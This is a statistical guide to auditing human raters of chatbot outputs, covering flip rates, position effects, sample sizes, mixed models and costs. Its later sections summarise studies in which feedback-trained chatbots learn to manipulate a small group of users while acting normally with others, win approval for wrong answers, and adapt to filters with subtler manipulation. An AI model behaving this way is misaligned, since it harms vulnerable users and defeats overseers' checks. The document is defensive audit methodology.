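To measure excess flips, the auditor randomly divides the returning items into two arms, one unchanged and one reworded. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for a 20% flip rate and 0.21 for a 30% one. With n items in each arm, the standard error of the difference is √(0.37/n). Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to the 10-point difference gives:

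n = 2.8² × 0.37 / 0.10² = 290

A slightly more exact formula for comparing two groups, used in Stevenson's (2021) *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives 293. Each of the 580 items needs two verdicts, so the audit needs about 1,160.

| Repeat flip rate | Flip rate under the change | Items in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
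| 20% | 22% | 6,500 |
| 32% | 42% | 360 |

Halving the excess roughly quadruples the sample.

### Position effects

For a swap test, the auditor can score each pair +1 if the rater chose the first-shown response twice, −1 if the rater chose the last-shown response twice, and 0 if the same response won both times. The average score is the position effect, f − l. Its variance is the flip rate minus the square of the position effect, and for small effects the square hardly matters. If 20% of pairs flip, finding a 4-point effect takes:

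n = 2.8² × 0.20 / 0.04² = 980 pairs, each judged twice

*The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains how to do this calculation in the free program G*Power. The inputs are the share of flipped pairs, here 0.20, and the ratio of f to l. For a 4-point effect, f is 12% and l is 8%, so the ratio is 1.5.

Detecting a 5-point effect takes about 630 pairs, or 1,260 verdicts, if the same raters judge both orders. If different raters judge each order, the auditor compares two shares, such as 52.5% choosing A when it comes first and 47.5% when it comes second. Each verdict has a variance of about 0.25, so the audit needs 2.8² × 0.50 / 0.05², or about 1,570 verdicts per order and 3,140 in all. Using the same raters takes 60% fewer verdicts because comparing each rater's two verdicts cancels out most of their preference between A and B. This advantage shrinks as raters become less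 consistent, and disappears if they change their verdict on half of all pairs.

A 10-point position effect adds only 1 point to the flip rate, as the section on swapping showed. Distinguishing a flip rate of 21% from one of 20% takes more than 25,000 items in each arm, but detecting the same effect with f − l takes about 160 pairs.

The usual test for paired verdicts is McNemar's, which ignores the pairs that didn't flip and checks whether the flips split evenly between the two directions. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compare five versions and advise against the exact version, which textbooks recommend for small samples, because it misses too many real effects. They prefer the mid-p version, whose false-alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5% in 9,595 scenarios. In the invented swap test, with 20 flips towards the first-shown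 response and 8 towards the last, the exact version gives p = 0.036 and the mid-p version gives p = 0.024.

### Items on which raters split evenly

Some effects never show up in the flip rate, however large the sample. In the flip model, if a rater is equally likely to choose either response at the first showing, half the verdicts flip whatever the probability q of choosing A at the second. The direction of the flips does change, as these expected results for 100 items show:

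| Second showing | A, then B | B, then A | Total flips | Net movement to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (q = 0.5) | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Reworded (q = 0.9) | 5 | 45 | 50 | 40 |

About two dozen reworded items would detect a shift this large. An audit should therefore always count flips and also compare the share of verdicts each response received at the two showings.

The blind spot arises when individual raters are undecided or when different people give the first and second verdicts. If half the raters firmly prefer A, the other half firmly prefer B, and the same people judge both times, no verdict flips on an exact repeat, so every rater whose verdict the rewording changes adds to the excess.

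To test a rewording, the auditor can toss a coin to decide which response in each pair to reword, then count how often verdicts move towards the reworded response. The random choice cancels out any general drift towards one chatbot, so the formula for position effects applies. If 30% of verdicts flip, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 940 items.

### Many verdicts from one rater

These sample sizes assume that every item provides independent evidence, but twenty verdicts from one person tell the auditor less about raters in general than one verdict from each of twenty people. Suppose each of m verdicts has variance v, and any two from the same rater have correlation r. Their total then has variance mv + m(m − 1)rv, where independent verdicts would have mv. Dividing one by the other gives the design effect, the factor by which the sample has to grow:

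design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

With m = 20 and r = 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the sample must nearly double. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations fall between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20, the sample would have to be 4.8 times as large.

In a swap test, r measures how much raters differ in their position habits. If 20% of pairs flip, r = 0.05 means that individual raters' position effects have a standard deviation of about 10 points. This is what the correlation does to the 980 pairs needed for a 4-point effect:

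| Pairs per rater | Design effect | Pairs needed | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 1,176 | 236 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 1,911 | 96 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 3,381 | 68 |
| 200 | 10.95 | 10,731 | 54 |

With fewer than 49 raters, no number of pairs would be enough.

When the auditor compares exact repeats with rewordings, each rater should get both. A rater who often changes verdicts will then do so in both conditions, so subtracting the rate of changes on repeats from the rate on rewordings removes most of that inconsistency. It remains in the result if some raters get only repeats and others only rewordings.

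### Raters and items are both samples

Items vary too. A position effect may be strong on long answers and absent on short ones, so an audit with few items gives little information about the rest. The debate study with 369 judges had this problem because it compared speaking orders on just four stories.

Suppose 20% of pairs flip, and position effects have a standard deviation of 10 points across raters and another 10 across items. With R raters, I items and N pairs judged twice, the squared standard error is about:

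0.01/R + 0.01/I + 0.18/N

| Raters | Different items | Pairs judged twice | Smallest effect with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 8.3 points |
| 20 | 250 | 5,000 | 6.7 points |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 6.5 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.5 points |

If all the pairs were independent, 1,000 of them could reveal an effect of 4 points. Doubling the number of raters in the first row helps slightly more than using five times as many items, and costs less than half as much. The design in the last row works best, with no more verdicts than the first, because each of its 50 raters judges 20 items that nobody else sees.

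*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of ignoring who gave which rating. The researchers used existing human ratings to simulate one model that matched the raters and another with 30% of its responses randomly altered, then tested whether they could detect the difference. With 5,000 ratings of chatbot safety, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored raters' identities and 0.045 when they tracked them. For online comments that the same people had rated in batches of 20, tracking identities raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. They tried only a few sample sizes, so the true increase could be between twofold and tenfold.

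Their method, the bootstrap, also suits audits. A program draws raters at random from those in the audit, allowing repeats, and does the same for items. It then recalculates the result from the drawn raters' verdicts on the drawn items. After about a thousand rounds of drawing and recalculating, the spread of the results shows the uncertainty due to both raters and items. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility (2020)* recommends mixed-effects models instead, which estimate the variation between raters and between items separately. It also found that common designs, such as three workers rating 100 items, usually had too little statistical power.

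### More items or more raters per item

Research on ranking AI systems gives conflicting advice about whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or on more raters for each item. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) favour more items in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They collected nearly 140,000 of professional translators' ratings of translated segments, with three translators judging each document. From these ratings they simulated hundreds of smaller studies and measured the probability that every significant difference between systems in one study had the same direction in another.

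Rankings were consistently more stable when one translator rated each document than when two translators rated each of half as many documents. Giving the same translator every system's version of a document helped even more, roughly doubling stability for English–German compared with unrestricted assignment. An auditor gets a similar benefit from having the same rater judge both versions of an item.

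Pandita, Korn and colleagues (*Forest vs Tree*, 2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from simulations based on ratings of toxicity, safety and job-related tweets. They could often detect the difference between two models with 1,000 ratings or fewer, but nearly always needed more than ten raters per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, 2024) likewise found that five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures.

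Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Korn and Welty explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that more items help when the goal is to match the majority verdict, while more raters help when the goal is to capture the range of opinion. Riley and colleagues only wanted average scores, and their raters were trained experts, who might need less averaging than crowdworkers.

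An audit that estimates an average position effect or flip rate is closer to the translation study, so it should usually spread its verdicts over many items, with one or two raters on each. Testing whether a particular item's verdict is fragile takes many raters on that item.

### What a pilot can tell the auditor

The calculations require a flip rate, which the auditor may not know in advance. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 verdicts when comparing two chatbots. The auditor measures the difference δ between the pilot's win rate and 50%, then collects about 2.63/δ² verdicts for 90% power. In Lee's example, one chatbot wins 56% of 50 verdicts, so δ is 0.06 and the full study requires about 731 verdicts.

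But the 95% interval for that win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true rate is 63%, about 156 verdicts would be enough, and if it is 50%, there is no effect to detect. A small pilot can't reliably estimate the effect the main study is meant to measure. The auditor should choose an effect size that would matter in practice and use the pilot to estimate the flip rate. If 20 of 100 pilot pairs flip, the true flip rate is probably between 12% and 28%, so detecting a 4-point position effect will take between 590 and 1,370 pairs. This range is wide but still useful for planning.

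Lee also warns against reading an inconclusive result as evidence of no difference. If an audit of 980 independent pairs estimates the position effect at zero, with 20% of pairs flipping, the 95% interval extends 2.8 points in each direction. Reporting that interval is more informative than saying the audit found no effect.

### Several tests and a fixed plan

An audit might test the effects of position, warmth, confidence, length and time of day, each at the 5% level. If none of them has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each has to reach the 1% level. Keeping 80% power then requires about 49% more verdicts, which raises 980 pairs to about 1,460.

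An audit costs less if it names one main test in advance and treats the rest as exploratory. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models (2026)*, which tested AI models and not people, did this with a single test of six models combined and made no correction for multiple comparisons. That is reasonable for the combined test, but the paper also says that finding an effect in the same direction in five of the six models is stronger evidence than any single comparison. If each model were equally likely to go either way, at least five of the six would agree 22% of the time by chance.

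The auditor should write down the main test, the sample size, the treatment of ties and the rules for excluding raters before seeing any results. Chen and Eger excluded 38% of their crowdworkers for failing attention checks, a rule that doesn't depend on the verdicts. Even with rules like this, an auditor who chose among several after seeing the flip rates could pick the one that gave the most striking result.

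### Stopping early

Checking the results after every batch and stopping as soon as they become significant increases the chance of a false alarm. With five equally spaced checks, each at the 5% level, that chance rises to about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%. An auditor who plans five checks can hold the total at 5% by requiring p below about 0.016 at each. This plan requires a larger maximum sample, about 1,200 pairs instead of 980, but the audit will often end much sooner if the effect is strong.

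*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops confidence intervals that remain valid however often someone checks the results. AI judges rate every item, and people label a random selection that favours items whose human labels are hard to predict. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the method needed about 870 human labels on average for an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

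An ordinary 95% interval of that width, calculated once at a sample size fixed in advance, needs at most about 385 labels. The option to stop at any moment can therefore add more labels than stopping early saves. That option makes sense for continuous monitoring of a rating platform, but a fixed sample or a few planned checks are better for a single audit with a known budget.

### The price of a complete audit

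Chen and Eger paid about 1,500 euros to have five people judge each of 1,000 pairs of arguments, or 30 euro cents per judgment. Each judgment answered two questions about the pair, and the arguments were short, averaging about 126 words and punctuation marks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants from Prolific earned 14 dollars an hour for a task of about 30 minutes with 15 selected pairs. This comes to about 47 US cents per pair, though participants spent part of the time describing their own lives to the software.

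Suppose an auditor wants to detect a 5-point position effect and a 10-point excess from rewording, with 20% of verdicts flipping at baseline and r = 0.05. After allowing for the design effect, 62 raters who each judge 38 returning items would be enough:

| Returning items | Per rater | Total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 | 434 | Measure the repeat flip rate |
| Swapped | 20 | 1,240 | Measure the position effect |
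| Reworded | 7 | 434 | Measure excess flips and their direction |
| Control edits | 4 | 248 | Check that raters are reading |

To end up with 62 usable raters, the auditor might recruit 100, since some will fail attention checks or not come back. Each of the 100 judges 38 pairs, which gives 3,800 first verdicts. Two weeks later, the remaining 62 judge their 38 returning pairs mixed with 38 new ones, which adds 4,712 verdicts. A smaller share of returning pairs would disguise them better but require more verdicts. At two minutes a pair, the second round takes each rater about two and a half hours, so it should be spread over several sittings.

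The total is 8,512 verdicts, which would cost about 2,600 euros at Chen and Eger's price or 4,000 dollars at the Prolific price, before platform fees. If raters took four minutes to judge each pair of responses, the Prolific cost would double.

The edited items also need checking. If the auditor prepares 217 rewordings and 62 control edits, and two people each spend ten minutes on every one, the checking takes 93 hours and costs 1,300 dollars at 14 dollars an hour. That brings the whole audit to about 5,300 dollars. A developer who is already paying for the first verdicts and the new items needs to pay only for the checking and the 2,356 returning verdicts, which cost about 1,100 dollars.

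Experts cost more, but researchers don't always publish what they paid them. Riley and colleagues say only that their translators received fair market wages. At an assumed 100 dollars an hour, the verdicts alone would cost about 23,600 dollars if 62 experts all finished.

Finding 62 experts may be harder than paying them. Seven translators rated the English–German documents in that study. If an auditor recruited seven experts whose position effects had a standard deviation of 10 points, the audit would have 80% power to detect an average effect among such experts only if it was about 11 points or more, however many pairs each one judged. This limit comes from sampling experts, so it doesn't apply if the auditor only wants to know about those seven.

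### Which verdicts to audit

Auditing all 10,000 verdicts in a dataset would cost about 4,700 dollars at the Prolific price. A full audit removes the need to choose which items to include, but repeats would make up half of all the work. Raters would soon expect them and try to remember their answers, which would bias the flip rate downwards.

Auditing a random 5% or 10% of verdicts is cheaper and gives an unbiased picture of the dataset. The margin of error depends on the number of items sampled, not the percentage. With a 20% flip rate, it is about 3.5 points for 5% of 10,000 verdicts and about 11 points for 5% of 1,000. A random sample will include few items of any rare kind, such as medical questions, so it may miss a problem confined to them.

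Auditing only close calls tests the verdicts most likely to flip, but it overstates the flip rate for the whole dataset. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants failed to repeat 41% of slight preferences and 26% of strong ones. The overall figure of 32% is probably too low for that dataset, because strong preferences made up 61% of the retest but only 43% of the full data. Weighting the two rates by their shares of the full data gives 35%. Verdicts on more typical pairs might flip even more often, because an AI model chose the retested pairs, 15 of each participant's 100, for their substantial differences.

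Excess flips are also least informative on close calls, because many raters are almost equally likely to give either verdict. An auditor who concentrates on close calls should rely on the direction of the flips instead.

A compromise is to sample close calls more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 verdicts are close calls with a 40% flip rate, and the other 7,000 have a flip rate of 15%. The true overall rate is then 22.5%. If the auditor repeats 20% of the close calls and 5% of the rest, the raw flip rate among the repeats will be about 31%. Counting each repeated close call five times and each of the others twenty times brings the estimate back to 22.5%. Gao and colleagues use the same kind of weighting. It works only if every item has some chance of selection, because an auditor who never repeats clear verdicts can't estimate how often they flip.

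## Flagging single outputs or describing the rater pool

A rater might prefer a confidently worded answer about a mortgage, then reject it two weeks later after the auditor has made the wording plainer. The reversal may be a random mistake, or it may be evidence about that answer, the rater, raters in general or the chatbot that wrote the answer. The auditor can find out only by grouping it with other reversals, and how they are grouped determines which decisions the audit can support.

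| What the result is about | Flips to group together | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One output | All raters' flips on that output | Discard its label |
| One rater | That rater's flips on all items | Retrain the rater |
| The rater pool | All flips under one presentation change | Correct an average, such as a chatbot's win rate |
| A system | All flips on that system's outputs | Distrust its approval ratings |

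Discarding a particular label is hard to justify, because the evidence has to be about that label.

### What one flip is worth

Call an output exploitative if it wins approval through something other than merit, such as a confident tone that hides a false claim. Suppose 1% of outputs are exploitative, and that plainer wording flips 60% of verdicts on them but only 20% of verdicts on ordinary outputs. Among 10,000 outputs, 100 are exploitative. If one rater judges each output in both wordings, 60 of the exploitative outputs and 1,980 of the ordinary ones will flip. The chance that an output with a flip is exploitative is:

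(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 0.006 / 0.204 = 2.9%

An auditor who discarded every label that flipped would lose 2,040 labels to remove 60 bad ones, and 40 bad ones would remain.

Ten raters per output give much better evidence. If each rater flips independently with probability f, the chance that exactly k of the ten flip is C(10,k) × f^k × (1 − f)^(10 − k), where C(10,k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from ten. Adding up the results for six to ten flips gives 63.3% for exploitative outputs and 0.64% for ordinary ones. An output with six or more flips is therefore exploitative with probability:

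(0.01 × 0.633) / (0.01 × 0.633 + 0.99 × 0.0064) = 50%

| Flips needed for a flag | Exploitative outputs flagged (of 100) | Ordinary outputs flagged (of 9,900) | Chance that a flagged output is exploitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 83 | 325 | 20% |
| 6 or more | 63 | 63 | 50% |
| 7 or more | 38 | 9 | 82% |

The six-flip rule misses 37 of the 100 exploitative outputs and requires 200,000 verdicts. Half of the 126 outputs it flags are exploitative. That is accurate enough for choosing which outputs to examine, since someone who spends ten minutes on each flagged output will find 63 real problems in 21 hours. But a flag alone is weak grounds for accusing a developer of manipulating people. The 50% figure also depends on the assumption that 1% of all outputs are exploitative, and in practice nobody knows the true rate. If it is only 0.1%, a flagged output has just a 9% chance of being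 exploitative.

### Close calls flip most

The calculation also treats all ordinary outputs as equally likely to flip, but close calls probably flip more often, as the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested. Suppose a tenth of the ordinary outputs are toss-ups that flip half the time and the rest flip 16.7% of the time, which keeps the average at 20%. The six-flip rule would then flag 373 toss-ups and 22 other ordinary outputs along with the 63 exploitative ones. The chance that a flagged output is exploitative would fall from 50% to 14%.

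This is a serious objection to flagging by flip count, but checking the direction of the flips largely resolves it. A rater with a constant probability of choosing either response can't flip more than half the time, so a 60% flip rate means the rewording affected verdicts. For example, raters might choose an exploitative output 90% of the time in its original wording and 37.5% of the time in plainer wording. Then 56% of raters will choose the original and reject the plain version, while only 4% will do the opposite. If the choice is a toss-up in both wordings, 25% will flip in each direction.

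The auditor can therefore count only the raters who chose the original and rejected the plain version. Requiring six such raters flags 54 exploitative outputs and about 20 ordinary ones, which raises the chance that a flagged output is exploitative to 73%. A rewrite that accidentally drops a piece of evidence will produce the same one-way pattern, so someone should recheck the rewording of every flagged output before concluding that the original is exploitative.

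### A cheap screen, then many raters

Most of the 200,000 verdicts go to outputs that one rater could have cleared. In a two-stage audit, one or two raters judge every output in both wordings, and ten new raters then judge only the outputs that flipped. These figures return to the simpler assumption that all ordinary outputs flip 20% of the time:

| Audit | Verdicts | Exploitative outputs flagged | Ordinary outputs flagged |
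|---|---|---|---|
| Ten raters on everything, 6 or more flips | 200,000 | 63 | 63 |
| One-rater screen, then 6 or more of ten | 60,800 | 38 | 13 |
| One-rater screen, then 5 or more of ten | 60,800 | 50 | 65 |
| Two-rater screen (either flips), then 6 or more of ten | 113,000 | 53 | 23 |

The one-rater screen saves about 70% of the verdicts but loses 40 exploitative outputs before the second stage. Lowering the second threshold to five recovers some of the loss. Adding a second screening rater recovers slightly more but takes nearly twice as many verdicts. The ten raters should be new, and the auditor should leave the screening flips out of the final count. Every suspect has at least one screening flip by definition, so including them would inflate all the flip rates.

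Screening verdicts by how annotators read would not require them to judge anything twice. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who went back and forth between two responses at least twice disagreed with other annotators more often, while those who reread a response agreed more often. Disagreeing with others is different from changing one's own verdict, though, and hesitation may mainly identify close calls.

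Raters may not hesitate over exploitative outputs. Wen and colleagues found that after a model had trained on approval, people more often marked its wrong answers as correct with high confidence. A screen based only on slight preferences or hesitation would miss such outputs. The auditor should also send a random sample of unflagged outputs to the second stage to estimate how many exploitative ones the screen missed.

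### Judging a rater

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15–20 repeated items per person for decisions about raters. That is enough to raise a suspicion about a rater but not to settle it. A rater with a true flip rate of 20% has about a 96% chance of flipping on one to seven of 20 repeats, and someone who tosses a coin for every verdict has a 13% chance of flipping on seven or fewer.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency varied continuously, with no clear divide between good and bad raters, and that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted it. In their analysis of harm ratings, differences between topics accounted for about half of the variance in inconsistency, and differences between raters for only 11%. This suggests that retraining individuals may achieve less than rewriting the instructions for difficult topics.

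Ghafouri and colleagues' measure probably overstates the role of topics. It compares the spread of a rater's scores within a topic with the spread over random sets of prompts, so even a careful rater will look inconsistent on a topic that mixes mild and severe prompts. They advise reviewing a flagged rater's work before excluding the rater. A developer can also keep the rater's labels but give them less weight in training. The researchers leave open whether either approach produces a better reward model.

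### One model for the whole pool

A mixed model uses all the verdicts at once to estimate how much of their variation comes from items, raters and the presentation change. It usually works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because effects can add up on that scale without pushing a probability above 1 or below 0. Suppose each item pairs an output from the chatbot under study with a rival, and some raters see the chatbot's output in plainer wording:

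log-odds of choosing the chatbot's output = overall level + item + rater + wording effect × (1 if plain, 0 if original)

The item term is high for outputs that nearly everyone prefers, and the rater term is high for people who generally like this chatbot. The wording effect is a fixed effect, meaning a single number for the whole pool. The item and rater terms are random effects, meaning they are assumed to come from bell-shaped distributions whose spreads the model estimates. The auditor can also let the wording effect vary by rater and by item, which shows whether everyone responds to wording a little or a few people respond a lot.

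*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows why the rater term matters. Seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories, with the two stories in each pair written by different AI models. In one match-up, GPT-5 won 60% of the votes against GPT-4o. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the story pairs but kept the same readers, GPT-5 led at least 99.9% of the time. The mixed model, which also allowed for having only seven readers, gave a 95% interval of 43.4% to 77.5% for GPT-5's win rate. In 12 of the 18 statistical models the researchers fitted, votes varied more between readers than between story pairs.

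The researchers attribute the disagreement to real differences in taste, but they had no repeats, so they can't tell taste from inconsistency. All seven readers also saw each pair in the same order, so the pair term includes any position effect. Adding a term for order only helps if order varies between readers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) includes such a term in its model of AI judges' votes, but not in its model of human votes on the ResearchQA dataset. Fitting the models also requires knowing who gave each verdict, and Pandita and colleagues note that public benchmarks often omit rater identifiers.

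### Pulling estimates towards the average

Mixed models handle small samples by moving each rater's or item's estimate towards the average, a correction known as shrinkage. For a rater with n swapped pairs, the estimate is roughly:

w × rater's own position effect + (1 − w) × pool's position effect

w = variance between raters / (variance between raters + variance of one pair's score / n)

Suppose position effects have a standard deviation of 10 points across raters, so the variance between them is 0.01, and one pair's score has a variance of 0.2. With 20 pairs, the weight on the rater's own effect, w, is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01), or 0.5. If a rater's measured effect is 30 points and the pool's average is 4, the estimate is 17. With 200 pairs, w rises to 0.91 and the estimate to about 28.

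Shrinkage makes sense because the raters with the most extreme results are usually extreme partly by luck. It reduces the average error, but it will understate a real 30-point habit until the rater has judged many pairs.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, divides variation in scores among its sources. Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, credits it to Lee Cronbach and colleagues. Older reliability figures dealt with one source of error at a time, such as the occasion or the test questions, and averaged over the rest. Generalizability theory estimates them all from one study, including combinations of sources, such as a judge who favours a particular person.

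Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, gives an invented example in which raters score people's essays on several prompts. Lasting differences between writers have a variance of 0.25. Writers doing better on some prompts than others adds 0.15, raters favouring particular writers adds 0.04, and the remaining error adds 0.12. If each person writes on three prompts and two raters mark every essay, the generalizability coefficient, which measures how reliably the average scores rank the writers, is:

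0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6) = 0.74

Doubling the raters to four raises this to 0.78, while doubling the prompts to six raises it to 0.82. The tester can therefore use the estimates to decide whether to add raters or prompts.

In an audit, items replace writers and versions of the presentation replace prompts, so the 0.15 would measure how much the ranking of items changes between versions. An auditor can adapt a ratio that *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses for AI models, dividing this variance by the sum of itself and the item variance. That would give 0.15/(0.15 + 0.25), or 38%. A ratio near 100% would mean that a verdict applies to an item in one particular wording and gives little information about the item itself.

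The method is still used, for instance to compare human and AI markers in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025). According to *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research*, mixed models can estimate the same variances. They are usually more convenient for an audit because they don't require every rater to judge every item.

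One person's verdict can reveal little about an item. In the story study, average reliability across five literary qualities, such as empathy and authenticity, was 0.08 for one reader and 0.33 for the average of seven. Based on the single-reader figure, a reliability of 0.8 would require about 46 readers per pair.

### The same responses, rated singly and in pairs

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked whether disagreement in preference data comes from the items, the annotators or the form of the question. They took 720 conversations, each with two possible AI responses, from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic released. Thirty-three graduate students judged them in two formats, rating each response alone from 1 to 5 in one and choosing the better response or neither in the other. Two students judged each conversation, and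 each of them used both formats.

| Comparison | Same preference |
|---|---|
| Two people, both rating responses singly | 54% |
| Two people, both comparing pairs | 59% |
| One person, singly and in pairs | 60% |

A person who changed formats matched their own earlier preference about as often as they matched someone else using the same format. In the single format, the preferred response is the one that got the higher rating. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, shows a clearer difference, at 0.50 within a person across formats and about 0.40 between people.

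The first response won 43% of the paired comparisons and the second won 37%. Responses in the first position had also received higher ratings when students saw them alone, so Dsouza and Kovatchev reasonably conclude that these responses were better on average and that position didn't cause the preference.

They also conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item. They called an item ambiguous if its two annotators differed by at least three points, and most items that were ambiguous in one format were not ambiguous in the other. The overlap between the two sets was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sizes of the disagreements correlated at 0.2 across formats.

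But two people are too few to show whether an item is ambiguous, and we would expect low overlap from such a noisy test. Suppose a tenth of the items divide annotators sharply half the time, whatever the format, and the rest do so 8% of the time. About 12% of items will then look ambiguous in each format, and 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.08², or 3.1%, will look ambiguous in both. That is about a quarter of the 12%, which matches the study's overlap of 0.25, even though the format in this example has no effect on which items are ambiguous.

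The study also lacks a repeat flip rate. People's preferences differed between formats 40% of the time, but in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* 32% of preferences changed on repetition even though the format stayed the same. The disagreement clearly isn't a fixed property of the items, but because the study didn't ask any students to repeat the same format, it can't show how much of the 40% came from the format and how much from ordinary inconsistency.

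### Comparing systems

An auditor can test whether training on approval has taught a chatbot to exploit raters without identifying any exploitative outputs. The auditor collects outputs from before and after the training, and raters judge each one against a rival output twice, once in the original wording and once in plainer wording. The auditor then compares how much the verdicts depend on wording before and after the training.

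The contests in the two groups have to be equally close, because otherwise the group with more toss-ups will flip more often, whichever system it came from. Suppose the auditor matches them so that outputs from both systems beat their rivals 70% of the time. Plainer wording leaves the older system's win rate at 70% but lowers the newer one's to 50%. The flip rates are then 42% and 50%. Detecting the 20-point fall in win rate takes about 170 outputs from each system, compared with 600 for the 8-point difference in flip rates. Exact repeats would not reveal any difference between the systems, since both systems' verdicts would flip 42% of the time.

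The auditor should use other raters' verdicts to measure how close each pair is. If a rater's first verdict mistakenly makes a pair look one-sided, the next will often correct it, and matching pairs on the first verdict would count those corrections as flips. The rewording should also keep the text equally clear. Training may have taught the newer system to explain things better, and raters would then be right to penalise a muddled rewrite.

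Wen and colleagues matched answers in a similar way when they compared a model's answers before and after training, though they had an answer key. No evaluator saw a question twice, and to measure how often people approved wrong answers, the researchers used only questions that both versions of the model had got wrong. On programming problems, approval of wrong answers rose by 18.3 percentage points after training. The match was still imperfect, because a program that fails one obscure test is much harder to catch than one that never runs, though both are wrong.

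If the newer system's win rate depends more on wording, the developer should stop treating its approval ratings as a measure of quality. Reporting the win rate for both wordings would be a sensible correction.

### Rare cases that an average hides

Pool averages can conceal severe harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users in therapy-like conversations rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no large change.

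Language models played the users, so the study doesn't show how common such people are, but a pool of human raters could easily miss a group as small as 2%. If rewording moves 2% of raters by 60 points and doesn't affect the rest, the average effect is 1.2 points. If 20% of verdicts flip, an audit would need about 11,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. A pool of 50 raters has a 36% chance of including none of the affected raters.

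The spread of rater effects in a mixed model doesn't solve this. In the example, the standard deviation is about 8 points, which could equally come from a pool in which many raters each respond slightly. Shrinkage also pulls the estimates for the few affected raters towards the average. An auditor should therefore plot each rater's unshrunk result, give the outliers more items, and recruit people who resemble the users at risk. But if the chatbot misbehaves only with certain users, no choice of raters will help unless the sample includes outputs from conversations with those users. Flagging is worthwhile here because a handful of dangerous replies matters even if the average is fine.

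### When raters or systems adapt

Raters who know that flips count against them have an incentive to look consistent. They could keep notes, or follow a simple rule such as always choosing the longer response. Ghafouri and colleagues advise spreading the audit items out so that annotators can't detect them. Keeping pay independent of the flip rate and including control edits also help. Raters can know that audits take place without knowing which items belong to one.

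Systems can adapt to the audit without having any information about it. If a developer discards every flagged output before training, the exploitative outputs that remain are those that raters approve of in every wording the auditor tried, and training will favour them. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they used AI judges to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The filter reduced harm in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation.

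A developer can limit this by keeping some audits separate from training. The developer can use flags from one set of outputs to decide which labels to discard, then compare systems using other outputs, other raters and presentation changes that the filter never used. If the filter finds fewer flips after each round of training but the separate audit doesn't, the system has probably adapted to the filter.
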